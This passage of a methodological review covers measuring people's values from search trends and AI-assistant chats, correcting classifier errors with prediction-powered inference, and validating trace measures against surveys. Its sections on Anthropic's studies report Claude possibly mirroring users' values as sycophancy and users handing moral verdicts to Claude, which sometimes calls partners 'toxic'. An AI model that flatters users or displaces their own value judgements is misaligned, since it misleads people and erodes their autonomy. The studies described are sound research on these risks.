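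### The move from search engines to AI assistants

Another problem for long search series is that people now take many of their questions to AI assistants. In November 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at about a fifth of Google's (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). That figure includes only questions for which ChatGPT searches the web. ChatGPT may not search when someone asks whether to give up a job to care for a parent, so the figure could leave out many of the questions most relevant to values.

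*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Among 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, but 20 to 30 weeks later they were down by about 39% of their earlier average, relative to households that had not yet started. The households chose when to start, perhaps because of a new job or project, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole decline. Google still reached about 49% of households each month, which shows that a platform can keep its users even when they search on it much less.

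The loss is also uneven. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts, existing users who had searched little cut their conventional searches by about 36%, while heavier searchers showed no clear fall. Shi and colleagues also found weak evidence of fewer visits from search to online tools and brand websites. They suggest that an assistant can replace a search for help with a task more easily than a search for a video or discussion.

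If AI assistants replace some kinds of searches more than others, a search index can change even when people's concerns don't. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 searches ask for advice on personal decisions. Assistants then take over 40 of those 100, but only 90 of the other 900. Advice now makes up 60 of 870 searches, or 6.9% instead of 10%, so an index of its share falls from 100 to 69. Subjects that people still look up on search engines gain share for the same reason.

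Google's results pages have also changed, with 18% of searches in March 2025 producing an AI summary, according to Pew Research Center data reported by Fortune (2025). People who find their answer in the summary may not need a second search. Google Trends excludes the searches that Google's AI features run internally, but it cannot recover the questions that people have stopped typing.

Comparing value-related terms with unrelated ones helps only if both have lost searches to ChatGPT at the same rate. It is safer to treat the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as a separate series, unless researchers can follow the same people's questions across both search engines and ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues could follow households across both, but they could not see what people had asked ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether questions that express values moved there faster than other questions.

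## Reading values in conversations with AI assistants

A search log might contain only "care home costs", while a chat log might show that the user promised her father he could stay at home and is afraid of losing her job over it. But much of the text in chats reveals little about the person who sent it.

### Whose words a chat contains

People write social media posts for other people, whom they may want to persuade or impress, whereas most messages to an AI assistant are instructions. Users ask for a shorter email, a working program or a holiday plan, and any value expressed in the message may reflect the task rather than the user's own values. They also paste in letters and articles that someone else wrote, and ask the assistant to play characters.

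Suppose Nadia asks an AI assistant to shorten her employer's mission statement, which praises loyalty and tradition. She then has the assistant play a ruthless interviewer to practise for a promotion, and later mentions that she would turn the promotion down if it meant moving away from her mother. A classifier applied to the whole conversation could find tradition, power, achievement and benevolence, but only her remark about her mother is good evidence of her own priorities.

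### From conversations to value labels

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to extract values from chats. Its main purpose was to find out which values Claude expresses, but the researchers labelled users' values too. They began with about 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked through Clio, the privacy system described earlier, so no researcher read the conversations. The method has five steps:

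1. **Find conversations that may involve values.** A model rated how much subjective judgement each task required of Claude, from 1 to 4. Naming the capital of France is level 1, explaining photosynthesis is level 2, planning two weeks in Italy is level 3, and advising someone on whether to become a vegetarian is level 4. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.
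2. **Separate the speakers.** One prompt asked for the values in Claude's messages and another for those in the user's. The second told the model to ignore text that users had shared for editing but had not written themselves, and requests for information that expressed no value judgement.
3. **Label the values.** The model described each value in one to four words or answered "none". It made up its own labels instead of choosing from a list such as Schwartz's, and produced 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users.
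4. **Group the labels.** An algorithm put Claude's values with similar meanings together, and a language model named the groups. The researchers then corrected the names by hand. They ended up with 266 small groups, 26 larger ones and five broad categories: practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal.
5. **Check the results by hand.** Six people reviewed the models' output on conversations that users had submitted as feedback.

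The first step suits a study of Claude better than a study of its users. Someone who asks how much notice they must give before leaving work to care for a parent may be acting on a deeply held value. But their question has a factual answer, so the filter would probably exclude it.

Free-form labels let the researchers find values that established lists lack, such as analytical rigour, but they make change harder to measure. If users mention "family bonds" one year and "family closeness" the next, the first label becomes less common and the second more common, even though users' values haven't changed. Huang and colleagues describe a hierarchy only for Claude's values, so measuring a trend in users' values would first require grouping the users' labels and then applying the same groups to every period.

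In the manual check, reviewers agreed with the subjectivity filter on 97.8% of 90 conversations. They then reviewed the value labels for 80 conversations and accepted 98.8% for Claude and 93.8% for users. These figures are high partly because the test was lenient. Reviewers saw the model's labels and reasoning, and judged whether the labels adequately covered the values they would have named themselves, so someone who would have written "independence" could accept "autonomy". The researchers did not test whether two reviewers agreed with each other. In the study of X posts described earlier, people who rated posts independently agreed far less. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points for users' values.

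### Why only stated values counted for users

Huang and colleagues counted values implied by Claude's choices, but only values that users stated explicitly, because inferring more would have intruded on users' privacy. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, they could count "personal agency" as one of Claude's values.

They give the example of someone choosing between a resort and a modest campground for a family reunion. If the user writes that everyone should come and that the reunion should strengthen family bonds, the model should record "family bonds". It should not infer that the user values economic inclusivity, even if the user mentions that one option costs more.

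Under these rules, 54.9% of the subjective conversations contained no value from the user, while only 1.4% contained no value from Claude. Much of this difference comes from the rules. A separate prompt, which classified how Claude responded to the user's values, also allowed for values that the user strongly implied. With that prompt, only 35.7% of conversations had no user values. The gap of 19 percentage points is about 59,000 conversations. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to how much the stricter rule missed.

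Leaving this material out matters because people's choices can be better evidence of their values than their statements. A user who rejects every job outside their home town shows a priority without stating it. The rule also overrepresents people who explain themselves. If users start writing longer messages, as Copilot's users did in 2024, more of them may give their reasons, and stated values will seem to become more common even if nobody's priorities have changed.

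Even the values users did state are often narrower than the ones social scientists study. The most common was authenticity, in 3.8% of conversations, followed by efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%), then professionalism, directness and thoroughness. Most of these are qualities of a good piece of work. Authenticity appeared most often when people were creating marketing content, writing fiction or preparing career materials, so although it sounds more personal, some of these users may only have wanted an advert that sounded sincere.

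The researchers also ran their prompts on a few conversations from WildChat, and the results show how easily the requirements of a task can be mistaken for the user's values. One user wanted shorter product titles for artificial vegetables and fake pudding cups, and the model listed clarity, conciseness and efficiency as that person's values. Another user demanded proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the model listed "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". Those labels may be right, but the user also asked for something a human could have written, so the text may have been for an assignment. To track broad values such as security or tradition, it would be safer to give the model fixed definitions and ask it whether the user wants these things in life or only in the text.

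### How users' and Claude's values go together

Claude mostly supported the values users expressed. Huang and colleagues found strong support in 28.2% of the subjective conversations and mild support in 14.5%. Together, these were about two-thirds of the conversations in which the user expressed any value. Claude acknowledged the user's values neutrally in 9.6% of the subjective conversations, reframed them in 6.6%, and resisted them mildly in 2.4% and strongly in 3.0%.

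Reframing was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships. In these conversations, users often expressed the values of self-improvement or physical attractiveness, and Claude responded with values such as emotional validation. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content. If a user valued deception, for example, Claude tended to express honesty and harm prevention.

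Users and Claude often expressed the same value, which the researchers call mirroring. To tell whether this happens more than chance would produce, one has to allow for how common the value is on each side. Users expressed authenticity in 3.8% of conversations and Claude did so in 6.0%. If the two were unrelated, both would express it in

3.8% × 6.0% ≈ 0.23% of conversations.

The actual figure was 1.65%, about seven times as high. The researchers used chi-square tests to compare observed and expected counts in this way for thousands of pairs of values. In a second sample, they found mirroring in about 20% of supportive conversations, 15.3% of those where Claude reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those with strong resistance.

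Mirroring can occur without Claude or the user adopting the other's values, because the task may call for the same value from both. In the conversation about fake pudding cups, the model recorded clarity and efficiency for both because the user asked for short titles and Claude supplied them. The same language model labelled both sides, so it may have used the same words for both more readily than separate annotators would. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the paper for general readers, adds that some mirroring may be sycophancy, where Claude tells users what they want to hear, and that the results can't be used to distinguish this from appropriate empathy.

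The study also did not record who expressed a value first. Huang and colleagues assume that Claude usually follows the user, who speaks first. But in a long conversation, users can pick up Claude's words. If Claude tells someone to set healthy boundaries and they later write that they value boundaries, the extraction prompt could attribute the value to them alone. A study of users could reduce this problem by analysing their opening messages separately. This would also give some protection against mistaking the influence of a newly released assistant for a change in users' values, since different versions of Claude expressed somewhat different values.

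All the conversations in the main sample come from a single week, so they cannot show change. The privacy system would also make a trend harder to interpret, because it normally let the researchers relate only two features of a conversation at a time. They had to process a second sample of 1.5 million conversations to study users' values, Claude's values and the type of response together. Anyone who wanted to know whether a value had become more common within the same kind of task would have to plan, before collecting the data, to relate the value, the task and the date.

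### When users ask Claude to judge for them

An assistant might also change its users' values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude could have distorted people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They call a value judgement distorted if it doesn't reflect the person's own values, and they follow Schwartz's definition of values.

Anthropic illustrates the idea with someone deciding whether to leave a job. This person values creative fulfilment most, but gives more weight to titles or pay after talking to Claude. A transcript seldom shows what someone really cares about, so the researchers could not measure such distortion directly. They instead measured the potential for it, which they define as the user delegating moral judgements to the AI.

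They rated this potential on four levels. The rating is "none" if Claude helps users work out what they value themselves. It is "moderate" if a user regularly relies on Claude for value judgements, for instance by asking "Am I a good person?", and "severe" if the user systematically treats Claude's moral judgement as superior to their own. Conversations in which Claude only agrees with a judgement the user has already made do not count.

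The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. In a test on 50 conversations, its ratings on seven scales matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

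Role-play caused some errors too. One classifier meant to detect users who treated Claude as an authority also flagged conversations in which users had told Claude to call them "Master".

The potential for distorted value judgements was severe in about one in 2,100 conversations, or roughly 700 in the sample. It was moderate in about one in 210 and mild in about one in 70. In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked who was right or whether they had behaved badly, and rarely argued with the answer. Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

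### A rise in the feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that period, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share covers beliefs and actions as well as value judgements.

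The rate rose partly because conversations on the riskiest subjects became more common. But it also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics cannot explain the whole increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time the rise began, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, which suggests that the new models were at most part of the cause. Users may also have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback.

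Better models could even have produced a rise by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 1,000 users each rate a conversation, 400 of them because Claude made a factual or coding error, and 20 of the other 600 conversations have potential for distortion. If a better model halves the number of errors and 200 users therefore no longer leave a rating, the share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rises from 2% to 2.5%, although nobody has started to rely more on Claude's judgement.

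Another reason ratings are a poor basis for this trend is that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If satisfied users became more likely to leave a rating, such conversations would become more common in the data.

### Why potential for influence is not value change

In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgement. This is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the method generally relied on signs of regret in the same conversation, and people may regret a decision without returning to tell Claude. The researchers also never found a clear example with which to test the classifier, so nobody knows whether it would detect one.

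Even a confirmed distortion would not necessarily be a value change, because it may not last. Someone might accept Claude's harsh verdict on a friend one evening and return to their usual priorities the next day. A value change can also occur without distortion, if the new priority is truly the person's own. For example, a user might talk through a difficult choice with Claude, decide that family should come before career, and live accordingly for years.

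The study could not distinguish these cases because it examined each conversation in isolation and did not measure what users valued beforehand or months later. The figure of one in 2,100 can help researchers decide where to look for an assistant's influence on values, since it identifies situations in which people hand over moral decisions, but it cannot be used to calculate how many people's values changed.

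### Trials, field logs and simulations

*Long-term Measurements*, a 2026 paper by Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that researchers should study how people change over months of using chatbots. It lists "value and goal drift" among the possible long-term effects, but this is still mostly a hypothesis. The two papers it cites for the effect make conceptual arguments about personalised AI and human-AI relationships, and neither measures a change in users' values.

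Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to collect evidence on long-term effects:

| Design | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Can show what caused a change; combines chats with questionnaires | People drop out; they may behave differently when observed; most trials last only weeks |
| Field logs | Record ordinary use by many people, sometimes over long periods | Cannot establish causes; companies hold most of the data; chats may reveal more than people agreed to share |
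| Simulated users | Cheap; expose nobody to harm; can explore future risks | Become unrealistic over long periods; can reproduce stereotypes; cannot reveal risks absent from the training data |

A trial could randomly give some people an assistant that offers moral verdicts and others one that asks what they care about. If the groups' answers to a values questionnaire then diverged, the difference between the assistants would be the likely cause. But the trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe last three to twelve weeks, which is probably too short to detect a gradual change in values or to tell a lasting change from a temporary reaction.

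Field logs can cover years, but many other things happen to people in that time. If a user expresses security values more often after a year with Claude, the cause might be a new baby or a lost job. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher controls everything that happens to the simulated user. They can't provide evidence that real people's values change, since a language model plays the user, but they could help test a measuring method. For example, a researcher could build in a change of known size and see whether a value classifier detects it.

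### The missing studies

Mitchell and colleagues find that few datasets follow people's conversations over long periods. They call for more data that pair conversations with psychological measurements of the same people, as some short trials already do. Sharma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own results and call for interviews, analysis across several conversations, and randomised trials.

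Mitchell and colleagues also want measures that detect changes in behaviour from the conversations themselves. These measures would have to account for the time between messages. A user who mentions money worries ten times in one evening may be working through a single bill, but if they mention them once a week for ten weeks, security may have become a more lasting concern. A program that only counts mentions would not distinguish these cases.

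They also warn that scores inferred from text are only weak approximations of psychological traits unless researchers validate them. Someone who never mentions a concern may still have it. This is a particular problem for *Values in the Wild*, which counts a user who states no values as having expressed none. Some researchers have begun to have users help check the results. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had an AI extract values from people's casual chats and explain its conclusions to them.

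Each design has different weaknesses, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining them. To study values, researchers could add a trial to a donation study with a values questionnaire, like the one suggested earlier. They would randomly assign the people who donated their chats to different assistants for several months, then repeat the questionnaire when the trial ends and a year later. The participants' earlier chats would show whether their expressed values were already changing before the trial, and the final questionnaire would show whether any effect of the assistant had lasted.

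## Correcting classifier errors before comparing periods

In most of these methods, a classifier labels posts or chats, and a researcher counts the labels and compares the counts from different periods to find a trend. This comparison can be badly wrong even when the classifier labels most texts correctly.

### Why good labels can give bad counts

Two rates describe a classifier's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of texts expressing a value that the classifier correctly identifies. Its false positive rate is the share of all other texts that it wrongly labels as expressing that value.

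Suppose that 2% of posts express a value, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The classifier labels about 95% of posts correctly, but it marks 6.7% of them as expressing the value (1.8% correctly and 4.9% wrongly), which is more than three times the true share. Most posts don't express the value, so even a low false positive rate produces many false positives.

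In general,

measured prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

which is the same as

measured prevalence = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true prevalence

If both rates are equal in two groups, the first term drops out when the researcher subtracts one count from the other:

measured difference = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference

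*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example with party manifestos and news articles. In it, a classifier finds half of the sentences that express a value and wrongly marks 5% of the rest as expressing it.

| | Manifestos | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Rightly marked | 7% | 3% | |
| Wrongly marked | 4.3% | 4.7% | |
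| Measured prevalence | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.6 points |

The classifier shrinks the true gap of 8 points to 0.45 × 8, or 3.6 points, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Checking the overall total would not reveal it, because the two measured rates average 9.5%, close to the true average of 10%. Differences between periods shrink in the same way, so if a value's prevalence rose by one point in two years, this classifier would show a rise of 0.45 points.

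### When the error rates change

Attenuation hides real trends, but changing error rates can create false ones. Suppose the true prevalence stays at 10% and sensitivity at 50%, while the false positive rate rises from 5% to 7%:

first period: 0.5 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 9.5%

second period: 0.5 × 10% + 0.07 × 90% = 11.3%

The count has risen by 1.8 points with no change in values. If the error rates had stayed the same, the true prevalence would have had to rise by four points to produce the same increase.

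A change in language could easily alter a classifier's error rates. If young people start to write "safe" to mean "thanks", a classifier that associates the word with security will wrongly mark more of their posts. New vocabulary can also make the classifier miss more posts. If people begin to discuss security in words it doesn't recognise, and its sensitivity falls from 50% to 40%, the measured share of posts about security would fall from the first period's 9.5% to 8.5%, even if the true share stayed the same.

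Texts from different years can also differ in how hard they are to label. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reuses tweets that two trained annotators had labelled by each tweet's relation to content moderation. The annotators agreed on 93.9% of the tweets in a sample from 2020 and 2021, but on only 85.6% of those from January 2023. A classifier's error rates could well differ between two such samples too.

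### How the threshold sets the count

Yeste and Rosso tested these problems on ValueEval'24, a public collection of 2,648 news articles and manifestos in nine languages, which its organisers had machine-translated into English. Experts had labelled each sentence using the nineteen refined values. Yeste and Rosso trained their classifier on some documents, used others to choose settings and corrections, and kept 14,569 sentences for the final test. Their classifier performed about as well as the best competition entries on the English text.

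For each sentence, the classifier estimates a probability for every value, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or no. Yeste and Rosso compared several ways of setting the threshold:

| Threshold | Value mentions, compared with the experts' labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The default, 0.5 | 39% too few | 0.284 |
| The one with the highest average F1 | 28% too many | 0.335 |
| For each value, the one that marks as many sentences as the experts did in a labelled sample | Within 1% | 0.336 |

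The last two thresholds have almost the same F1, so F1 can't show which one gives the correct count. F1 doesn't take into account the sentences that a classifier correctly leaves unmarked. For a rare value, marking sentences more readily can therefore improve F1 by finding more true cases, even though it inflates the count.

The matched thresholds worked because the test documents resembled the labelled sample. But within single languages, the total was off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%. A threshold that suits ten years of posts taken together could likewise be wrong for each year. Resetting the threshold in each period so that the classifier always marks the same share of texts would erase any trend.

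Correct totals did not guarantee correct comparisons either. Yeste and Rosso compared each pair of the nine languages on each value, which gave 684 differences. With matched thresholds, these differences were 58% as large as in the experts' labels. The counts detected only 49% of the 126 differences that were statistically significant in those labels.

The measured differences between manifestos and news were 96% of their true size, but only by chance. The classifier wrongly assigned the value of concern for all people to 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, compared with 2.8% of the news sentences that lacked it. Manifestos also express this value more often, so their extra false positives widened the measured gap and happened to offset the attenuation. The threshold with the highest F1 exaggerated some differences, such as the manifestos' lead on stimulation, which it raised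 from 4.8 points to 8.5.

### Adjusted counts

An obvious remedy is to solve the formula for the true prevalence:

adjusted count = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The researcher estimates both rates by comparing the classifier's labels with human labels on a sample. In the example of manifestos and news, the corrected figures are (11.3 − 5) ÷ 0.45, or 14%, for manifestos and (7.7 − 5) ÷ 0.45, or 6%, for news, which restores the 8-point gap.

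This correction works only if the error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose a researcher measures them in the first of the two periods above and applies them to both. The first count correctly becomes 10%, but the second becomes (11.3 − 5) ÷ 0.45, or 14%. The correction has increased the false rise from 1.8 points to 4.

Yeste and Rosso found the same problem in their data. Adjusted counts and related methods multiplied the differences between manifestos and news by 2.6 to 3.9. The gap in concern for all people, for example, grew from 10.2 points to 30.4. Measuring error rates separately in each group removed the bias on average, but the rates were too imprecise for the method to detect any of the nine significant differences between the two.

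Two other corrections had serious drawbacks. One averages the classifier's probabilities after calibrating them so that about 30% of the sentences with a probability of 0.3 express the value. This got the total exactly right but shrank differences between languages to 37% of their true size. The other divides each difference by the shrinkage measured on labelled documents. This restored the differences between languages to about 90% of their true size on average but magnified the noise in small ones. The shrinkage measured for one kind of comparison also didn't apply to another. When Yeste and Rosso used the shrinkage between languages to correct differences between manifestos and news, they inflated the differences by 48%. Shrinkage measured between forums may therefore not apply between years.

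Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain why such methods give different estimates. Averages of calibrated probabilities assume that texts with a given score are equally likely to be true cases in both periods. Adjusted counts assume instead that the spread of scores among true cases, and among other texts, is the same in both periods. In simulations with a weak classifier, the wrong assumption could produce large errors. When the true prevalence had risen from 20% to 60%, averaging calibrated probabilities gave an estimate of 24%. In another simulation, where the true prevalence was 33%, an adjusted count gave 98%. With a strong classifier, the errors were about seven percentage points or less.

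A researcher usually doesn't know which assumption holds. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from a later period to find out, but the researcher can also use those labels to correct the classifier's errors in that period directly.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference does exactly this. It uses human labels to estimate how far the classifier's count is off, without assuming that the classifier is any good. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the estimate of an average has two parts:

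corrected prevalence = classifier's prevalence in all texts + average of (human label − classifier label) in the checked sample

Each label is 1 if the text expresses the value and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that in each of the two periods above, annotators check 1,000 randomly chosen texts:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's prevalence in all texts | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| Checked texts marked by the classifier | 95 | 113 |
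| Checked texts marked by the annotators | 100 | 100 |
| Correction | +0.5 points | −1.3 points |
| Corrected prevalence | 10% | 10% |

The false trend disappears because each period has its own correction. Real samples would not come out so neatly. When the collection of texts is very large, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the checked sample:

standard error ≈ standard deviation of (human label − classifier label) ÷ √(number of checked texts)

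In the second period, the classifier misses 50 of the 1,000 texts and wrongly marks 63, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with about 1.0 in the first period. The standard error of the difference between the periods is √(1.0² + 1.1²), or about 1.4 points using the unrounded values, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. The data are consistent with a real change of two points in either direction.

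Such a weak classifier doesn't help here. The human labels alone would give a margin of 2.6 points. Song and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference isn't always more precise than using only the human labels, though they describe refinements that address this. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would cut the margin to about 1.2 points.

Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels can also help, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues. When Yeste and Rosso combined calibrated probabilities with this correction, they detected 86% of the significant differences between languages. Their average error was 0.94 points, compared with 1.34 for the experts' labels alone. Some of this gain may be misleading, because a different team labelled the texts in each language and the correction reproduces each team's labelling habits.

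### Why the labels must come from every period

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used prediction-powered inference on 17.7 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023. A language model flagged tweets that portray someone as an enemy or attack them with contempt, and the two researchers labelled 1,000 tweets themselves. The correction lowered the estimated share of such tweets from 34.2% to 32.7%, with a 95% interval from 30.2% to 35.3%. Random variation among the millions of tweets would alone give a margin of about 0.02 points instead of 2.5, so collecting more tweets would barely have narrowed the interval.

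The correction raised the share by 2.6 points for right-leaning accounts and lowered it by 7.9 points for accounts that the researchers couldn't place politically. A single correction for all accounts would have hidden these opposite errors.

For their monthly figures, however, Pournaki and Olbrich applied the same correction to every month. They state that this assumes the classifier's errors stay constant throughout the period. Adding or subtracting the same number each month moves the whole line up or down but can't change its shape, so this correction can't remove a false trend caused by changes in those errors.

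### Classifiers that change without notice

The classifier itself may also change. Wu and Resnick used Perspective API, a free Google service that scores how toxic a comment is, to estimate what share of comments about news were toxic each week on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. In May, the service began giving many comments much lower scores. Without a correction, the estimates fell sharply on all three platforms at once, although the comments themselves had probably not become less toxic so suddenly.

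Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured such a change in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023, they rescored about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored by 2020. The number above the toxicity threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Anyone who had compared old scores for old posts with new scores for new posts could have reported a large fall in toxicity where none had occurred.

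*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Google's Perspective API. It criticises Google for retraining the model without version numbers or a list of changes. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers won't be able to score old and new texts with the same version, so a series that depends on the service can't continue.

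Language models from commercial providers carry the same risk. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that a general name such as "gpt-4o" can point to different versions over time, whereas a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one fixed version. Providers eventually retire even dated versions, so an open-weight model, which researchers can download and keep, is safer for a series that will run for years.

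The results depend on the instructions and settings as well as the model. Chen and colleagues preferred a single prompt for all moral categories, which raised the F1 score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) tested how models track beliefs in games and found that rebuilding the measurement set-up under the same model name changed the result by about the size of the effect being studied.

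### Are newer language models accurate enough?

Yeste and Rosso also counted labels from Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Depending on the instructions, it overcounted value mentions by 61% or 86%. After extra training on the experts' labels, it undercounted them by 54%. One version reversed a difference, labeling stimulation more often in news than in manifestos.

These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The recent models agreed with trained human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The researchers therefore question whether the human label should always take precedence.

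*JEV versus LLMs* compares labels for single texts, and agreement there doesn't guarantee an accurate trend. GPT-6 Luna labelled 91.1% of the older tweets correctly. If the other 8.9% were mostly false positives in one period and mostly missed cases in the next, the measured share could shift by many percentage points even if the true share stayed the same.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. It repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even the best models tested led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, which is where slow changes in values are likely to fall. Newer models should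 do better, but a researcher can't know by how much without human labels for the texts being studied.

The choice of model can also change the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeated a study of how Russian news attributes good and bad economic news to officials, using labels from eight language models. Only some of the models' labels reproduced the original finding.

### A procedure for comparing periods

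Together, these studies support the following procedure:

1. Save one version of the classifier with its instructions, settings and thresholds, and use it for every period.
2. Draw a random sample of texts from every period and have the same people label them, without seeing the dates or the classifier's labels. For a rare value, the researcher can include more texts with high scores, but must then weight them to undo the oversampling.
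3. Keep these texts separate from any used to train the classifier or improve its instructions. Otherwise, as Song and colleagues show, its errors will look too small and the margins will be too narrow.
4. Correct each period's count with that period's own sample, and only then calculate the change.
5. Keep a fixed set of labelled texts and run the classifier on it regularly, and whenever the provider, version or settings change, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends. If the labels change, label all the old texts again with the new version and recalculate the corrections. If that is impossible, start a new series.
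6. Include the uncertainty of the corrections in the final margin. Yeste and Rosso drew 2,000 new samples of whole documents, because sentences in one document tend to express the same values, and recalculated every threshold and correction each time. With posts or chats, it makes sense to resample whole users for the same reason.

The second step requires access to the texts, which outside researchers who use Anthropic's privacy system don't have.

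### How many texts to label

Yeste and Rosso recommend at least 20 labelled documents per group. With about 22 per language, prediction-powered inference detected 60% of the significant differences, compared with 51% for simple counts. With about 58 per language, it detected 86%, but with about six it did worse than simple counts.

This does not translate to 20 posts per year, because the documents were articles and manifestos, 22 of which contained more than 600 sentences. Yeste and Rosso compared languages rather than periods, and many of the significant differences they found were large. Even with all the labelled documents, the average error was almost one point, which is as large as two years of change in Australian views on obedience.

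Detecting a slow trend can require thousands of labelled texts. Suppose about 10% of texts express a value and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true change of one percentage point between two periods. By a rough calculation that assumes independent, randomly chosen texts, the researcher would need about 3,000 labelled texts from each period with the better classifier described above (90% sensitivity and 1% false positives). With human labels alone, the researcher would need about 14,000 from each period. Both numbers would be higher if the samples included several texts from the same user. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such samples more exactly.

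Few projects could afford 3,000 labels for every month and every value. A more realistic design chooses one or two values in advance and compares a few periods far enough apart for a lasting change to grow.

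## Checking trace measures against surveys

Even a perfectly corrected count of the texts that express a value doesn't show whether the writers hold that value, or whether their priorities changed when the count did. Researchers usually check this with surveys.

### Four kinds of evidence

A researcher can check a trace measure of values in four ways:

1. Individuals: people whose texts score high on a value also give it priority in a questionnaire.
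2. Places: regions or countries with high scores also score high in surveys.
3. Behaviour: the scores predict actions that should go with the value, such as volunteering in the case of benevolence.
4. Change: the scores rise or fall when people's priorities do, which is change validity.

In *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2024), Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues use "convergent validity" to mean agreement with an accepted measure, and "external criteria" to mean behaviour and other outcomes that a measure should predict.

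A measure can pass the checks on individuals, places and behaviour and still fail to track changes in values. Suppose a program scores tradition by how often people mention church. Religious people mention it more, so the scores agree with questionnaires. Religious regions also score higher, and the scores predict who will marry in church. But if Ruth, who runs her church's food bank, loses her faith and keeps running and posting about the food bank, her score stays the same. If the building then closes for repairs and she mentions church less, her score falls, though her values haven't changed since the week before.

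Even a measure whose scores never change can correlate with a later questionnaire. In the Dutch panel described earlier, people's ranks on a value in 2008 and 2020 correlated at 0.44 on average. A program that repeated everyone's 2008 answers would therefore correlate at about 0.44 with the 2020 questionnaire. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* describes low to moderate correlations between emotion in people's posts and their questionnaire answers, so the program would compare well with a measure based on real posts.

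A large sample doesn't by itself show that a trace measure can detect change. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compares more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey answers, but it mainly tests whether the tweets identify the happier US counties, not whether they detect a county becoming happier.

### How noise hides individual change

The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between people that is real rather than noise. A change score, the difference between someone's scores at two times, is usually much less reliable than either score. Subtraction removes most of the real differences between people, because these are similar at both times, but it keeps the noise from both measurements. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the formula, which assumes that scores vary equally at both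 waves and that their errors are unrelated:

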